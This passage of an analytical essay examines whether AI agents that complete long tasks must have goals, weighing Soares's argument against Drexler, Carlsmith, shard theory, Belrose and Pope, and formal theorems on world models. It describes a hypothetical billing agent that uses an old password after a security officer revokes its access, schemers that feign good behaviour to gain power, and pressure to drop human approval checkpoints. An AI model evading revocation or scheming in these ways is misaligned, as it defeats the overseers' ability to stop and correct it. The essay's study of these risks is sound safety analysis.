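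The comparison is weakest on the role of the manager. A human manager can redirect the work only as often as they check it and only as well as they understand it. If another AI takes over as manager, it has to work toward a distant outcome and revise the plan after surprises. Soares's argument then applies to that AI, however short-sighted the employees are.

### Where to draw the box

Some of the disagreement is about which part of the system to examine. One commenter, trying to state the case against Christiano fairly, imagined drawing a box around the language model alone. Someone who studied the box's inputs and outputs might find no worrying want. They might find one if the box also included a scaffold that keeps asking the model for the next step.

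A calculator, for example, turns sums into answers and responds to nothing else, so on its own it is a tool. If it is put inside a larger machine that uses sums to pursue some result in the world, the calculator hasn't changed, but the machine as a whole is no longer just a tool.

Suppose an engineer writes a loop to reconcile billing records overnight. It prompts a model for the next action, carries it out, and repeats until the invoice totals match. At midnight a security officer notices unusual traffic and revokes the system's password. The loop passes the error message to the model, whose output identifies another password in an old configuration file, and the loop uses it. The combined system has worked around a person's decision to stop it, yet the model only responded to one prompt at a time and would just as readily have given instructions for shutting the job down.

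The commenter who drew the boxes thought economic pressure could take this further. Systems that remove more obstacles are more useful, so developers give them more responsibility. After enough rounds, this might produce a dangerous system even if no one has trained a network with goals about the outside world. The commenter expected strong forces against this outcome and many safer alternatives along the way.

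Greenblatt's point about engineering still matters here, because the engineer can read the loop, and one extra line would make it stop whenever a person revokes its access. An unwanted aim inside a network is harder to correct. The box argument shows that danger doesn't require a hidden goal in the model, but people can inspect and repair the loop if they notice the danger in time.

Where we draw the system's boundary can mislead us in the other direction too. In the same discussion, one person argued that a superhuman oracle could design a fusion power plant without wanting anything. The reply, as with the rocket engine, was that a good designer has to foresee obstacles and revise the plan. Behavioural wanting depends partly on how a system connects to the world, so we can infer less from an oracle's lack of wanting about how it would behave once someone gave it tools.

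### Drexler's bounded tasks

Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, goes further than Christiano or Greenblatt. He thinks that AI systems don't have wants of their own by default, because training and evolution select for different things. An animal that fails to keep itself alive leaves no descendants, so all its other traits depend on survival. Training adjusts a network's parameters to improve its performance on tasks, and the network's own survival isn't part of the score. He calls the result responsive agency, meaning that the system applies its intelligence when someone prompts it or gives it a role. He compares AI systems with farm animals, which people bred to be useful and which are often worse at surviving in the wild.

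Drexler also points out that the argument about shutdown, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it, applies only to systems that act on final goals. Many people drop this condition. Being able to reason about such goals on request isn't enough to meet it. This is close to Christiano's objection to step 4.

For large projects, Drexler proposes copying how organisations already work. Some models write alternative plans, others assess them, and people choose between them. Other systems then carry out specific tasks with limited authority and resources, and others monitor the results so that the plans can be revised. In the billing example, one model might draft three migration plans and another might list what could go wrong with each. An engineer would pick one. A separate agent would then convert a single year's invoices, with four hours to do it and no permission to alter the old database.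 When the wrong months appeared, the monitoring system would report them to the planners.

This arrangement limits what each system may do, but Drexler wants every part to be as intelligent as possible. He says the problem of AIs resisting correction doesn't arise when the plans themselves include continual revision. He set out an early version of the idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which described advanced AI as a large collection of services in which agents are one kind of product and aren't necessary for progress. By the time of *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), he could point to models already directing specialised agents.

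Critics question how much the arrangement itself contributes. In an earlier post, Drexler contrasted single agents, whose open-ended goals may motivate secret plans to gain power, with collections of systems whose tasks have time and budget limits. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* replied that nothing prevents developers from giving a single agent the same limits. The commenter also thought a written plan isn't enough, and that people should examine the network's internal activity for signs that the plan is deceptive.

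A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* thought Drexler had been wrong to expect millions of AIs, because the trend was toward one huge system that acts as a unified entity. General-purpose models have taken over many jobs that once seemed to need specialised ones. Drexler can answer that the work can still be divided, with one very capable model filling every role. But if the planner, the assessor and the monitor are copies of one model, they may share its mistakes, and a fixed aim in one would probably be in all of them.

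His title, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, is also stronger than his position. In a footnote he lists ways systems can come to behave as if they had goals or sought to preserve themselves, including reinforcement learning in interactive environments, imitation of the people in the training data, designs that maintain persistent goals, and economic pressure. He calls this "contingent agency" and thinks people can address it through training, design and governance. He adds that a system trained to win a game isn't trained to want to play. Like Boudry's point about idle models, this counts against a drive to keep playing but not against strong steering during a game. Developers now train many agents by reinforcement learning in interactive environments, so conditions on his list are common.

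### The pull toward autonomy

One commenter on Soares's post thought that the argument over whether long tasks require wanting hardly mattered in practice. Agency is useful and isn't very hard to add, the commenter argued, so "people will rapidly agentize any oracle system". Users would give the system a goal, which may have subgoals, for anything more complicated than answering one email. Agents have spread since 2023, as the commenter predicted.

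Users have good reasons to give a system a goal and leave the steps to it. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of a driverless taxi, which would be useless if riders had to specify every action and which has to avoid accidents without time to consult anyone. The paper accepts that this autonomy reduces human control and creates risks. But riders can give the car a new destination as easily as they can a human taxi driver who knows every street. The pressure to build agents that work without constant instructions is therefore strong, but the pressure to build agents with lasting goals is much less clear.

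Another commenter worried that agents would acquire lasting goals as a side effect of reinforcement learning. Once people could use it to make their personal agents much more powerful, early adopters would visibly benefit and others would copy them. The resulting agents would have goals close to the intended ones but not the same.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) says that keeping the model separate from its scaffold makes systems easier to build from parts and to govern, but can also create bottlenecks and make systems sensitive to details of how the two connect. Developers can choose between bounded services, agents that keep the separation, and agents that integrate control more closely, and the paper describes trade-offs among the three in autonomy, robustness and oversight.

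Cost and speed count against each of the ways out that Byrnes lists. An agent that wants to act with integrity as well as finish its task would have stopped when it found the old password and waited until morning for a reply. The company would lose a night's work, and a training process that scored only finished migrations would mark the honest run as a failure. A bank would probably pay for an agent that doesn't use passwords it wasn't given, which creates pressure the other way. But customers can only reward this if they find out about it, and a finished database doesn't show how the agent got in.

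Designing an AI's motives so that treachery never becomes attractive takes research and a lot of testing, and the situations that matter most are ones the tests didn't include. A company that tests for another six months delays its product while competitors release theirs. The work may also have to be repeated for each new model.

Keeping people in the loop has the most obvious cost. Suppose a 200-step job takes an agent one minute per step, and a person needs three minutes to approve something. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem:

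| Human involvement | Total time |
|---|---|
| None | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Approval every 20 steps | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Approval at every step | 13 hours 20 minutes |

Requiring a person's approval every 20 steps seems to take little effort for the control it provides, and it may be enough when mistakes are easy to spot and reverse. But that estimate depends on the person always being available. If the agent reaches a checkpoint at one in the morning, it has to wait until nine, and the obvious way to avoid the wait is to remove the night-time checkpoints.

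## The reply that rules tied to particular situations are enough

If nobody is awake to approve the next step, the model has to handle surprises itself. Some of Soares's critics think it could do this with a large stock of learned rules. The billing agent might have separate rules for failed logins, mismatched totals and dates in the wrong format. Each would be a context-bound heuristic, a learned rule that applies in certain situations and does not depend on any representation of the final outcome. If most of the rules happen to favour a complete database, the agent will behave as if it wanted one.

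An agent that follows rules tied to particular situations would meet Soares's definition of wanting for as long as those rules kept working, so the dispute is about how far beyond the situations that produced them the rules keep working.

### How far a wasp and a chess engine can steer

People who write about AI call behaviour "sphex-ish" when it looks purposeful but rests on brittle rules. The word comes from *Sphex*, the genus of the digger wasp that Fabre interrupted forty times. Each time he moved her cricket, it was still close by and she had just checked the burrow, so she had everything she needed to finish the task. But her routine took no account of the check, so at that point she stopped steering towards her goal.

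The wasp in the other colony coped a little better, giving up the inspection after two or three rounds. If Anyone Builds It notes that an engineer who retold the story dropped Fabre's caveat, so the version that spread among computer scientists leaves her out. Perhaps her rules were a little less rigid, or perhaps both colonies were fairly flexible and the wasp that repeated herself had hit a glitch, something like an addiction. We can't tell these explanations apart by testing a single kind of obstacle. Similarly, an AI agent that runs a failing command forty times has a brittle spot, but we would need to try many other obstacles to learn how brittle the rest of its behaviour is.

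A chess engine handles a much wider range of situations, but it fails more abruptly outside that range. Chess has something like 10^44 legal positions, and a strong program plays well from practically all of them, including positions that no game has ever reached. If someone swaps two pieces on the board and enters the new position, the program finds a good move from there. If they don't enter the change, it keeps choosing moves for the old position, and if they overturn the board, it does nothing in response.

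A commenter on *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* used the example of the overturned board to pose a dilemma. If the engine counts as wanting to win, then we can learn nothing about a system's behaviour in the real world from the fact that it wants something. If the engine doesn't count, then a machine can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything.

Saying that the engine wants checkmate tells us more than the commenter suggests, because "it will try to win" predicts the engine's play better than any list of its habits could. But the prediction holds only inside the game, so a claim that a system wants something is incomplete until we specify the range of obstacles the system will keep working around to get it. No rulebook sets that range for an agent with a command line and a web browser, so people have to find it by testing.

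### Clean and messy goals

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, distinguishes two ways a system might come to pursue a goal. A clean system keeps its goal in one place, separate from the knowledge and reasoning that serve it, so if training changed the goal, the same knowledge and reasoning would serve the new one. In a messy system, goal-like behaviour comes from a tangle of local rules, impulses and desires, and it is hard to separate the goals from the skills and beliefs.

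Carlsmith admits that the distinction isn't fully clear to him, since even the cleanest planner consists of small computations that don't look goal-directed individually. He treats the difference as a spectrum and puts people somewhere in the middle. A person who hears an unfamiliar task described will work out how to do it and often do a decent job on the first attempt. Yet that person may not want a cookie until they pass the jar, and may follow a rule like "honesty is the best policy" without calculating when honesty would benefit them.

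Varied and novel tasks favour explicit reasoning about means and ends, while familiar tasks that must be done quickly favour local rules. A bond trader who has absorbed the right rules of thumb will often beat one who reasons through every trade, but the same rules would work badly for trading cryptocurrency.

The trade-off shows up in some simple arithmetic, again with invented numbers. Suppose that a task has 200 steps. A learned rule succeeds on 99.9% of familiar steps and always fails on an unfamiliar one. Explicit reasoning succeeds on 99% of steps of either kind. The chance of finishing the whole task is then:

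| System | 0.5% of steps unfamiliar | 2% of steps unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 30% | 1.4% |
| Reasoning only | 13% | 13% |
| Rules, with reasoning on unfamiliar steps | 81% | 79% |

Rules alone beat reasoning alone when fewer than about 0.9% of the steps are unfamiliar, whatever the task's length. Extra steps widen the gap between the two systems but don't change which is ahead, so a long task favours explicit reasoning only if a large enough share of its steps are unfamiliar.

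The mixed system does better than either of the other two, which may partly explain why people are in the middle of the spectrum. But it has to notice when a step is unfamiliar, which the wasp that kept inspecting her burrow failed to do.

Carlsmith expects AI systems around or somewhat above human level to remain sphex-ish to some extent, because they too will have limited resources and experience. He doesn't think this makes them safe, since people are messy and still seek power, but he thinks it complicates the usual picture of how training could produce a schemer. A small adjustment to the goal might be enough to turn a clean system into a schemer, but training would have to change a messy system's rules, tastes and habits of attention more broadly before the system could benefit from the new goal.

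### Doing the task and scheming

Carlsmith uses AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft, to illustrate the gap between doing a task well and scheming. AlphaStar adapts to certain kinds of variety in ways that reliably lead to a win, so it is plausibly goal-directed to some extent, but it is still brittle in other ways. It steers in far more situations than the wasp does but, like the chess engine, only within its game.

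Nobody thinks AlphaStar is a schemer. To be one, it would have to play well because it had worked out that playing well in training would bring it power later. That would require knowledge of its own situation and a strategy reaching years beyond the match, neither of which it needs to win at StarCraft.

Carlsmith suggests that the same gap may exist for more capable systems. A chatbot that learns from human ratings to answer short requests could earn much of its reward through good habits. A schemer can't rely on habits in the same way, because it must be ready to abandon its good behaviour when it calculates that doing so would gain it power. The chatbot's job doesn't require that calculation.

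A schemer might also be worse at the job. Carlsmith imagines two equally intelligent and fit applicants for work on a factory farm. Bob is a soft-hearted animal rights advocate who plans to donate his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals but loves doing every task on the farm efficiently. Fred will probably do better, because Bob's compassion will slow him down however hard he tries. If an AI system's values and skills are mixed together like this, a schemer might lose out in training to a model that simply likes the work. But Carlsmith points out that many people do well at jobs they don't love, including spies in governments they despise.

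AlphaStar is a favourable example for this argument because StarCraft is far from politics. That distance shrinks as the work gets longer and more varied. An agent that runs a software project for a month may have to predict what a reviewer will reject, save resources for later and do things now that will help in three weeks. An agent that can do all this has much of the reasoning needed for scheming. To scheme, it would also need a goal that outlasts the project, which the project itself doesn't require.

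### Many small drives

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope's shard theory gives a more specific picture of messy goals. They propose that training strengthens whatever computations led to reward, and that these become drives that switch on in situations like the ones where the reward came. A trained network would then have many drives and no single goal that ranks them all. Wanting a cookie when you pass the jar is a drive of this kind.

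Planning can serve a drive. Someone who has suddenly decided to have a cookie can reason carefully about where the cupboard key is. So a network might be good at working around obstacles while a drive is active, but have no plan that lasts after the drive switches off.

This picture is reassuring about some dangers but not others. Suppose the billing agent has one drive to get past failed logins and another to tell people when something looks wrong. When a security officer revokes its password, the drives conflict, and what the agent does may depend on how the error message is worded. One badly placed drive would be enough to make it use an old password. But a developer who sees this happen can train the agent on more cases of revoked access without having to overcome a goal that works against the correction.

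Human wants suggest how such drives might come and go. The commenter who compared passing wants to a pie business that closes without a struggle also described wants like a Go player's sense that a move is "elegant". The player seems to value this feeling for itself, but it also helps the player win and changes with experience. The commenter guessed, without much confidence, that such wants are more basic than fixed goals and more likely to appear in AI, and wished for a simple mathematics of them.

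Another commenter said that a person can pursue almost any goal for almost any length of time without devoting their life to one objective. This is good evidence that skill at pursuing goals can exist without a single master goal, but weaker evidence that there will be no lasting goals, because people do keep some wants for life.

### Whether goals are anything more than patterns of behaviour

Pope has also questioned whether there is a goal behind the behaviour at all. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply to the argument that training will probably produce schemers because many different goals could lead an AI to scheme, while only a few specific ones would make it behave well without scheming. They parody this argument by pointing out that far more functions memorise a set of examples than find the pattern in it, so by the same reasoning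 neural networks should fail on anything new. Yet trained networks do generalise. One learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems, even though almost every function that fits those 992 examples gets the other problems wrong.

A defender could say that goals are more basic than behaviour, so counting goals makes sense even though counting behaviours doesn't. Belrose and Pope call this assumption goal realism and reject it. Belrose later described this part of the essay as "an argument in the alternative", meant for readers who still accepted some form of counting. Belrose and Pope instead hold a view they call goal reductionism, that talk of goals is a way of sorting patterns of behaviour. On this view, an AI learns many context-dependent heuristics, which people may find it convenient to sum up as a goal.

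One of their three main reasons is that storing a goal separately makes a system less efficient. The system has to keep knowledge that would only help with other goals, and it can't take shortcuts that suit the goal it has. Engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from reusable parts. But a separate goal also makes a system more flexible, which gives developers a reason to accept the inefficiency if they want one agent to do thousands of different jobs. Carlsmith describes the same trade-off, and it doesn't settle which way general-purpose agents will go.

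Another reason is that an objective inside a system may not describe what the system does. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* gives the example of a hospital planner that asks a language model for many possible operation plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit and picks the plan with the lowest score. Belrose and Pope think that as the number of plans grows, the planner would find ones that fool the scorer, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than become ruthless about avoiding lawsuits. They think it wouldn't blackmail the hospital's managers, because nothing in the scorer's training would give such a plan an especially good score.

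The example shows that a system can do a lot of search toward a simple objective without pursuing it coherently. However, this planner is useless, since nobody gets an operation. Soares's argument is about systems that do finish hard jobs, and training on finished jobs would eliminate or change this planner.

The remaining reason comes from a puzzle about frogs. Where most small black dots are flies, a frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at black dots will eat equally well. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that natural selection therefore could not favour one over the other, and he took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope say he wrongly assumed that there is an exact fact about what the frog is aiming at. On their view, training only has to produce the right behaviour in the situations that a system is likely to meet, which is easier than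 giving the system an exact aim.

One commenter replied, much as Soares does with contraception, that the situations a system is likely to meet can change after selection ends, and gave the example of South Korea, where fertility has fallen to 0.78 children per woman. Another pointed to an experiment in which a network learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the network still went right. Putting the coin in random places in a couple of percent of the training runs fixed the problem. This supports Belrose and Pope's argument, because a little variety in training was enough, but someone first had to think of moving the coin.

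Carlsmith replied to the essay that the goals people explicitly represent seem to explain their behaviour. Someone buys a flight to New York because they want to be in New York and can see how the flight will get them there. He worries that goal reductionism can't capture this. He agrees that scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis if AI models have goals only in a thin sense. But if they reason about explicit goals as strategic people do, they have goals in a fairly strong sense, whatever we call them.

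Carlsmith's point holds for agents that write out a goal and plan toward it, as many now do, though that goal usually comes from their instructions. Belrose and Pope have a stronger case about goals that nobody has written down, because most observers have only behaviour as evidence of them. Experiments on models' internals, covered in a later section, can add to that evidence.

None of this contradicts Soares's definition. Belrose and Pope say in a footnote that an agent's goal can't change without a change in what it would do in some possible situation, which is close to wanting in the behaviourist sense. In discussion of the essay, they also said they hadn't meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals. They disagree with Soares about prediction. If an agent has a clean goal, we can use the goal to predict roughly what it will do in a situation nobody has tried. If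 it has a collection of heuristics, we have to look at what its training rewarded, and we may not be able to say much about situations far from those it was trained on.

### A forecast about novels

In 2023 a critic commenting on Soares's post, apparently Turner, tried to turn the dispute into a bet. He forecast that AIs would be able to do tasks such as writing books with foreshadowing without general goal-directedness that carries over from one situation to another. He gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI-written novels would win at least half the time against novels picked at random from a typical American bookstore. The judges would be people who didn't know which novels were AI-written, or language models that agreed with human judges at least 70% of the time on similar tasks.

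If that happened, he gave an 85% chance that AIs "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. Multiplying the two estimates gives a probability of about 60% (0.70 × 0.85 ≈ 0.60) for the claim that mattered to the dispute. He expected most agency in practice to come from scaffolds that prompt a model to plan, criticise the plan, carry it out and review the result.

The date has passed, and nobody seems to have run the comparison he described. The nearest evidence suggests that AI reached the standard for short pieces but not for whole books. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University compared three published short stories with three that ChatGPT wrote. Readers judged the AI stories better and more absorbing, according to *AI-written stories fool readers just fine* in The Indian Express. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports blind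 comparisons with expert writers, but only on excerpts of up to 450 words. According to the paper, a language model can't yet keep quality, theme and plot consistent across thousands of words by itself, though people can guide one through a book piece by piece.

*AutoFiction*, a platform with 41 AI-generated books, is closer to what the forecast was about. Its readers found interesting ideas and descriptions, but the books often lost coherence over long stretches, repeated themselves and had weak dialogue. The platform didn't compare its books blind with published novels, so it can't show for certain whether the forecast was right, but the first part had probably not come true by its date.

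Soares can count the loss of coherence as evidence for his view, but weak dialogue has nothing to do with wanting. A success would not have been strong evidence against his view, because a novelist who has settled the ending meets few surprises while writing.

The second part of the forecast was never precise enough to score. Turner admitted he didn't know how to define "tool-like" in a way Soares would accept. One reply was that this undefined part contained the whole disagreement, and another was that defining it would take many scientific advances. Turner said a bet between people didn't need a formal definition, and proposed asking a random sample of AI researchers to rate how much a system seemed to want things.

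A poll would be easy to run, but the researchers would probably rate the same system differently depending on the side they had already taken. A commenter suggested a stricter standard, under which a system is tool-like if it has no unconditional preferences about the outside world and almost no chance of behaving like a powerful agent that resists correction. This standard distinguishes a calculator from a scheming system, but the commenter noted that an idle rock also meets it.

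### What would refute the reply

The reply makes a testable prediction. An agent that depends on rules tied to particular situations should recover well from obstacles like those in its training and badly from others. Competent recovery from unfamiliar obstacles would therefore refute the reply. If the billing agent recovers from 90% of familiar obstacles and 85% of new ones, a stock of rules is a poor explanation of its behaviour. If it recovers from only 15% of the new ones, such rules are a more plausible explanation, as they are for the wasp.

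The obstacles have to be new to the model, which is hard to arrange because it has read descriptions of almost everything that goes wrong with software. Researchers could invent a file format or a set of accounting rules after training had finished. They would also have to keep the scaffold simple and give no hints, so that any recovery came from the model, and check that the agent was still working toward the original result. An agent that gets past an obstacle but leaves the invoices in the wrong database has not recovered. Limiting the number of attempts would make success by luck less likely.

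Defenders of the reply might say that the agent passed such a test by following a learned rule like "when something fails, find out why and try another way". But that rule isn't tied to any particular situation. An agent can only follow it if it can tell whether a new attempt has brought the result closer, so following it amounts to steering. As with Soares's own claim, defenders would have to commit beforehand, in this case to which obstacles they expect the rules to miss.

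An agent might pass the test without having a lasting goal, since a network in which many drives share one general ability to plan would also pass. Most agents will probably be somewhere between the wasp and a perfect planner, so the most useful result would be a curve showing how quickly recovery declines as the obstacles become less familiar.

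## What mathematical results say about agents that reach distant goals

Several researchers have tried to prove what must be true of any agent that reaches distant goals. Decision theorists usually describe a purposeful agent as one that maximises a utility function, a rule that gives a number to each way events could go. The claim that every capable agent maximises some utility function does not rule out any behaviour.

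### Why "it maximises some utility function" is empty

An agent that reruns the same failing command forty times and then stops perfectly maximises a function that gives the value 1 to the history in which it does exactly that and 0 to every other history. A function of the same kind exists for Fabre's wasp and for a rock that lies still. Behaviour chosen at random maximises a function that gives every history the same value.

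A function chosen only to fit an agent's past actions can't predict what the agent will do next. One function that fits the agent's first forty steps gives the value 1 to running the command again, and another gives it to deleting the database.

Savage and others proved that an agent whose choices obey certain axioms of consistency acts as if it maximised expected utility. People sometimes cite such theorems as evidence that advanced AI will have goals, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that one can fit a utility function and a set of beliefs even to a purely random agent, so such a fit gives no information about what the agent has learned.

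The claim becomes more informative if we restrict which functions count. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) mentions two ways to do this: leaving the system's own actions out of the function, so that it can reward only results such as the state of the database, and penalising complicated functions. To see the effect of the penalty, suppose each of the forty steps offered two options. A function that picks out the agent's exact choices would take about 40 bits to write down. If each extra bit halves a function's starting weight, this function's weight is 2^−40, or about one in a trillion. Forty coin flips would produce the same choices with the same probability, so the function predicts them no better than chance. A ten-bit goal such as "the invoice totals match" would do about a billion times better if it predicted all forty choices.

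A simple utility function can still be harmless if, like a calculator's, it concerns only the display. The worry about lasting goals applies only if the function is simple and also concerns the world outside the task. Soares's definition of wanting is meaningful as long as someone names the outcome before watching the agent.

### What an agent must know to reach distant goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a more substantial result about world models, meaning knowledge of how likely each action is to lead to each outcome.

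In this setting, the environment has a finite number of states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach this state eventually, then get that result on the next step", or a choice among several such sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent chooses each action based on the goal and the history so far.

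The theorem assumes that the agent is competent. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. If so, an observer who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can estimate the probability, p, of any transition with an error of at most:

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a copy command works 90% of the time, the agent can handle goals of depth 101, and δ is 0.1. The largest possible error is √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (100 × 0.9)) = √0.002, or about 0.045, so an estimate of the command's success rate from the agent's choices would fall between about 85.5% and 94.5%. Goals four times as deep would halve this limit. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success would have the same limit at depth 901.

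The proof infers the copy command's success rate from the agent's choices. The agent's goal is to run the command 50 times, a goal of depth 101, but it must first press one of two buttons. The left button commits it to at most k successes and the right button to more than k. The observer repeats the choice with increasing values of k. At k = 44, the chance of more than 44 successes is 62%, so a capable agent presses the right button. At k = 45, the chance of more than 45 is only 43%, so it presses the left one. It switches at 45 out of 50, which gives the success rate of 90%. In this case, an agent with δ = 0.1 would have to switch at the same point, so the bound is looser than necessary.

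Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is good only at immediate goals need not have this knowledge. To reach a state on the next step, it only has to know which action is most likely to work. Given two commands, it would choose the first whether they work 90% and 60% of the time or 20% and 10%. An observer therefore can't recover the probabilities from its choices, even if every choice is the best one.

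These results limit the argument that rules tied to particular situations are enough to reach distant goals. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so machines could behave intelligently without an internal picture of it. Under the theorem's assumptions, a set of rules that worked for enough deep goals would contain the same information as a model of the environment, however the rules were arranged. But Richens and colleagues note that they prove only that the information is there. The agent may not use it to plan, so the theorem doesn't rule out an agent that relies on a large enough collection of such rules.

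The theorem also doesn't require the agent to know much about rare events. If a fault has a 1% chance of happening at each step, the same agent's estimate of that chance can be off by up to about 1.5 percentage points. The agent could therefore act as if the fault never happens, though over 200 steps it would happen twice on average. Rare faults like this are one reason long tasks are difficult.

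### Where the assumptions fail

The theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other, that the probabilities never change, that the agent sees the whole state, and that it never chooses at random. Moving real billing records breaks several of these assumptions. Once someone wipes the old server, nobody can return to the starting state. The agent doesn't see the two date formats until the totals come out wrong, and a software update changes the probabilities.

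The theorem's obstacles are also milder than Soares's, because each is only an unlucky draw from odds that a competent agent has already learned.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes some of the theorem's assumptions and extends it to agents that choose partly at random. The guarantee is weaker, with an error of up to about 0.085 for the copy command instead of 0.045. δ must also be below one half, because an agent that always chooses between the two buttons by tossing a coin gets at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing.

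Cifuentes also proves the result for agents that can't see the whole state, but he finds this version counterintuitive. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline, so the agent can wander at random until it meets them, perhaps without knowing it. It only has to get the opening bet right. Cifuentes says that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. Real long tasks nearly always have deadlines, so I would put little weight on this extension as evidence about them.

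Competence on every goal is also a demanding assumption. In an experiment by Richens and colleagues, agents learned from random wandering in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version that needs only good average performance over a set of test goals, but an average can hide a large error about one important transition. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent isn't competent across the whole set of goals, its behaviour can fit more than one model of the environment, so an observer can't be sure of recovering each probability accurately.

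### The goal comes from outside

All these proofs take the goal as given. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), earlier theorems of this kind treat the agent as a mapping from a known task to a way of acting. The observer changes the goal and infers what the agent knows from how its bet changes.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that pursues one fixed outcome whatever its instructions say, because that agent would fail most of the test goals. It covers agents that are retargetable, at least across the goals in the test, like the system Christiano described. The theorem therefore supports half of Soares's picture, that agents that reliably reach many different distant goals must know a great deal about how the world works, but it doesn't show that they have a goal of their own.

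An accurate world model would still be useful to an agent that did have a goal of its own. Richens and colleagues note that such a model can in principle be used to find good ways of pursuing any well-defined objective, including ones the agent never trained on.

### How much a goal helps predict behaviour

Richens and colleagues infer an agent's knowledge of the world from its goal and behaviour. Other researchers use a system's behaviour and the world it acts in to work out whether it has a goal. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in treating a system as having goals when doing so helps us predict it.

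Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a comparison between two descriptions of a system. A "device" follows rules that link its recent inputs to its next move, while an "agent" pursues a goal. The two descriptions start out equally probable, and each becomes more or less probable according to how well it predicts the system's moves. A thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating if it's too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The neural network that proposes moves in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as wanting to win, though it can play at a high level by reacting to the board without searching ahead. A system can therefore be an agent in this sense without planning.

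A test of the method used a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles, the device description fit much better. It also fit better when the triangle followed the walls, although an observer might say that the triangle wanted to avoid the balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds favoured the agent description by about 940 to one. The agent description was also favoured when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, because it was hard to explain with simple rules how the triangle got there at all.

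In another run the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. The measure favoured the device description when the agent description allowed only one goal for the whole run, but favoured the agent description by a wide margin when the goal could occasionally change. A system can therefore be clearly goal-directed by this measure and still drop its goal partway through.

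MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than guessing at random does. For each level of success at the goal, they take the most random behaviour that reaches that level, which avoids assuming anything else about the system. They then use whichever of these behaviours best fits the choices. In the simplest case, where each choice is between two options and a fraction q of the choices go toward the target, the score per choice is:

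ln 2 + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

If the billing agent faces ten such choices and nine of them go toward a complete database, the score is 0.693 − 0.095 − 0.230, or about 0.37 nats per choice (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). An even split would score zero, and ten out of ten would score 0.69. The total over all ten choices is about 3.7 nats, so the goal makes this record about 40 times as probable as coin flips do. Nine choices out of ten away from the target would score the same, because the measure depends only on how far the record departs from an even split.

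Success at an easy task is weak evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues computed scores for the best possible behaviour in a small grid where the agent had to reach a target area without going over a cliff. As they enlarged the target area, the score for reaching it fell, because more kinds of behaviour would have reached it. This fits Soares's emphasis on obstacles, since success is stronger evidence of a goal when there were many ways to fail.

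The choice of target can also change the score completely. Suppose people tell an agent to go left half the time and right the other half, and it always obeys. It scores zero if the target is "ends up on the left" and the maximum if the target is "ends up where the instruction said". MacDermott and colleagues point out that people have to include the instruction when they measure an agent that follows instructions. Any system that never chooses at random also gets the maximum score if the target is its own actions, which is the empty utility function again. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that scoring a language model on the text it outputs wouldn't be very insightful.

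A high score also applies only to the conditions tested. In the experiment with the coin at the end of the video game level, the goals "go right" and "get the coin" would have scored equally well until someone moved the coin. The measure also requires running different behaviours in the environment, which may be impractical when the environment is large.

### Whether the goal is unified or lasting

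None of these theorems shows that an agent has a single goal. Richens and colleagues treat the agent as a closed box that takes in a goal and a history and returns an action, so their result holds whatever is inside. The box could contain a separate network for each kind of goal. It could even contain the model, the comparison script and the engineer who spotted the two date formats, and then much of the knowledge that the theorem guarantees might be the engineer's.

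The theorems don't show that a goal lasts beyond the task either. Nayebi proves that agents facing a mixture of conditions need a persistent internal state that tracks which condition they are in. He compares such states to basic functions of emotion, but they track circumstances, not aims. An agent might need to remember that it is working on the old date format without caring about dates once the job is done. Nayebi also says that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. The proofs apply equally to two agents that act identically on every test goal, even if one would pursue something else once the tests were over.

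Predictive measures have a similar limitation. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if all of an agent's influence on a later outcome passes through an earlier one, the agent scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. An agent aiming at an outcome next week will therefore also appear to aim at any outcome tomorrow that all its influence must pass through. This makes goals easier to detect, since evaluators don't have to wait a week. But a high score for finishing the migration tomorrow doesn't show whether the agent is aiming only at that or needs the finished database for something later.

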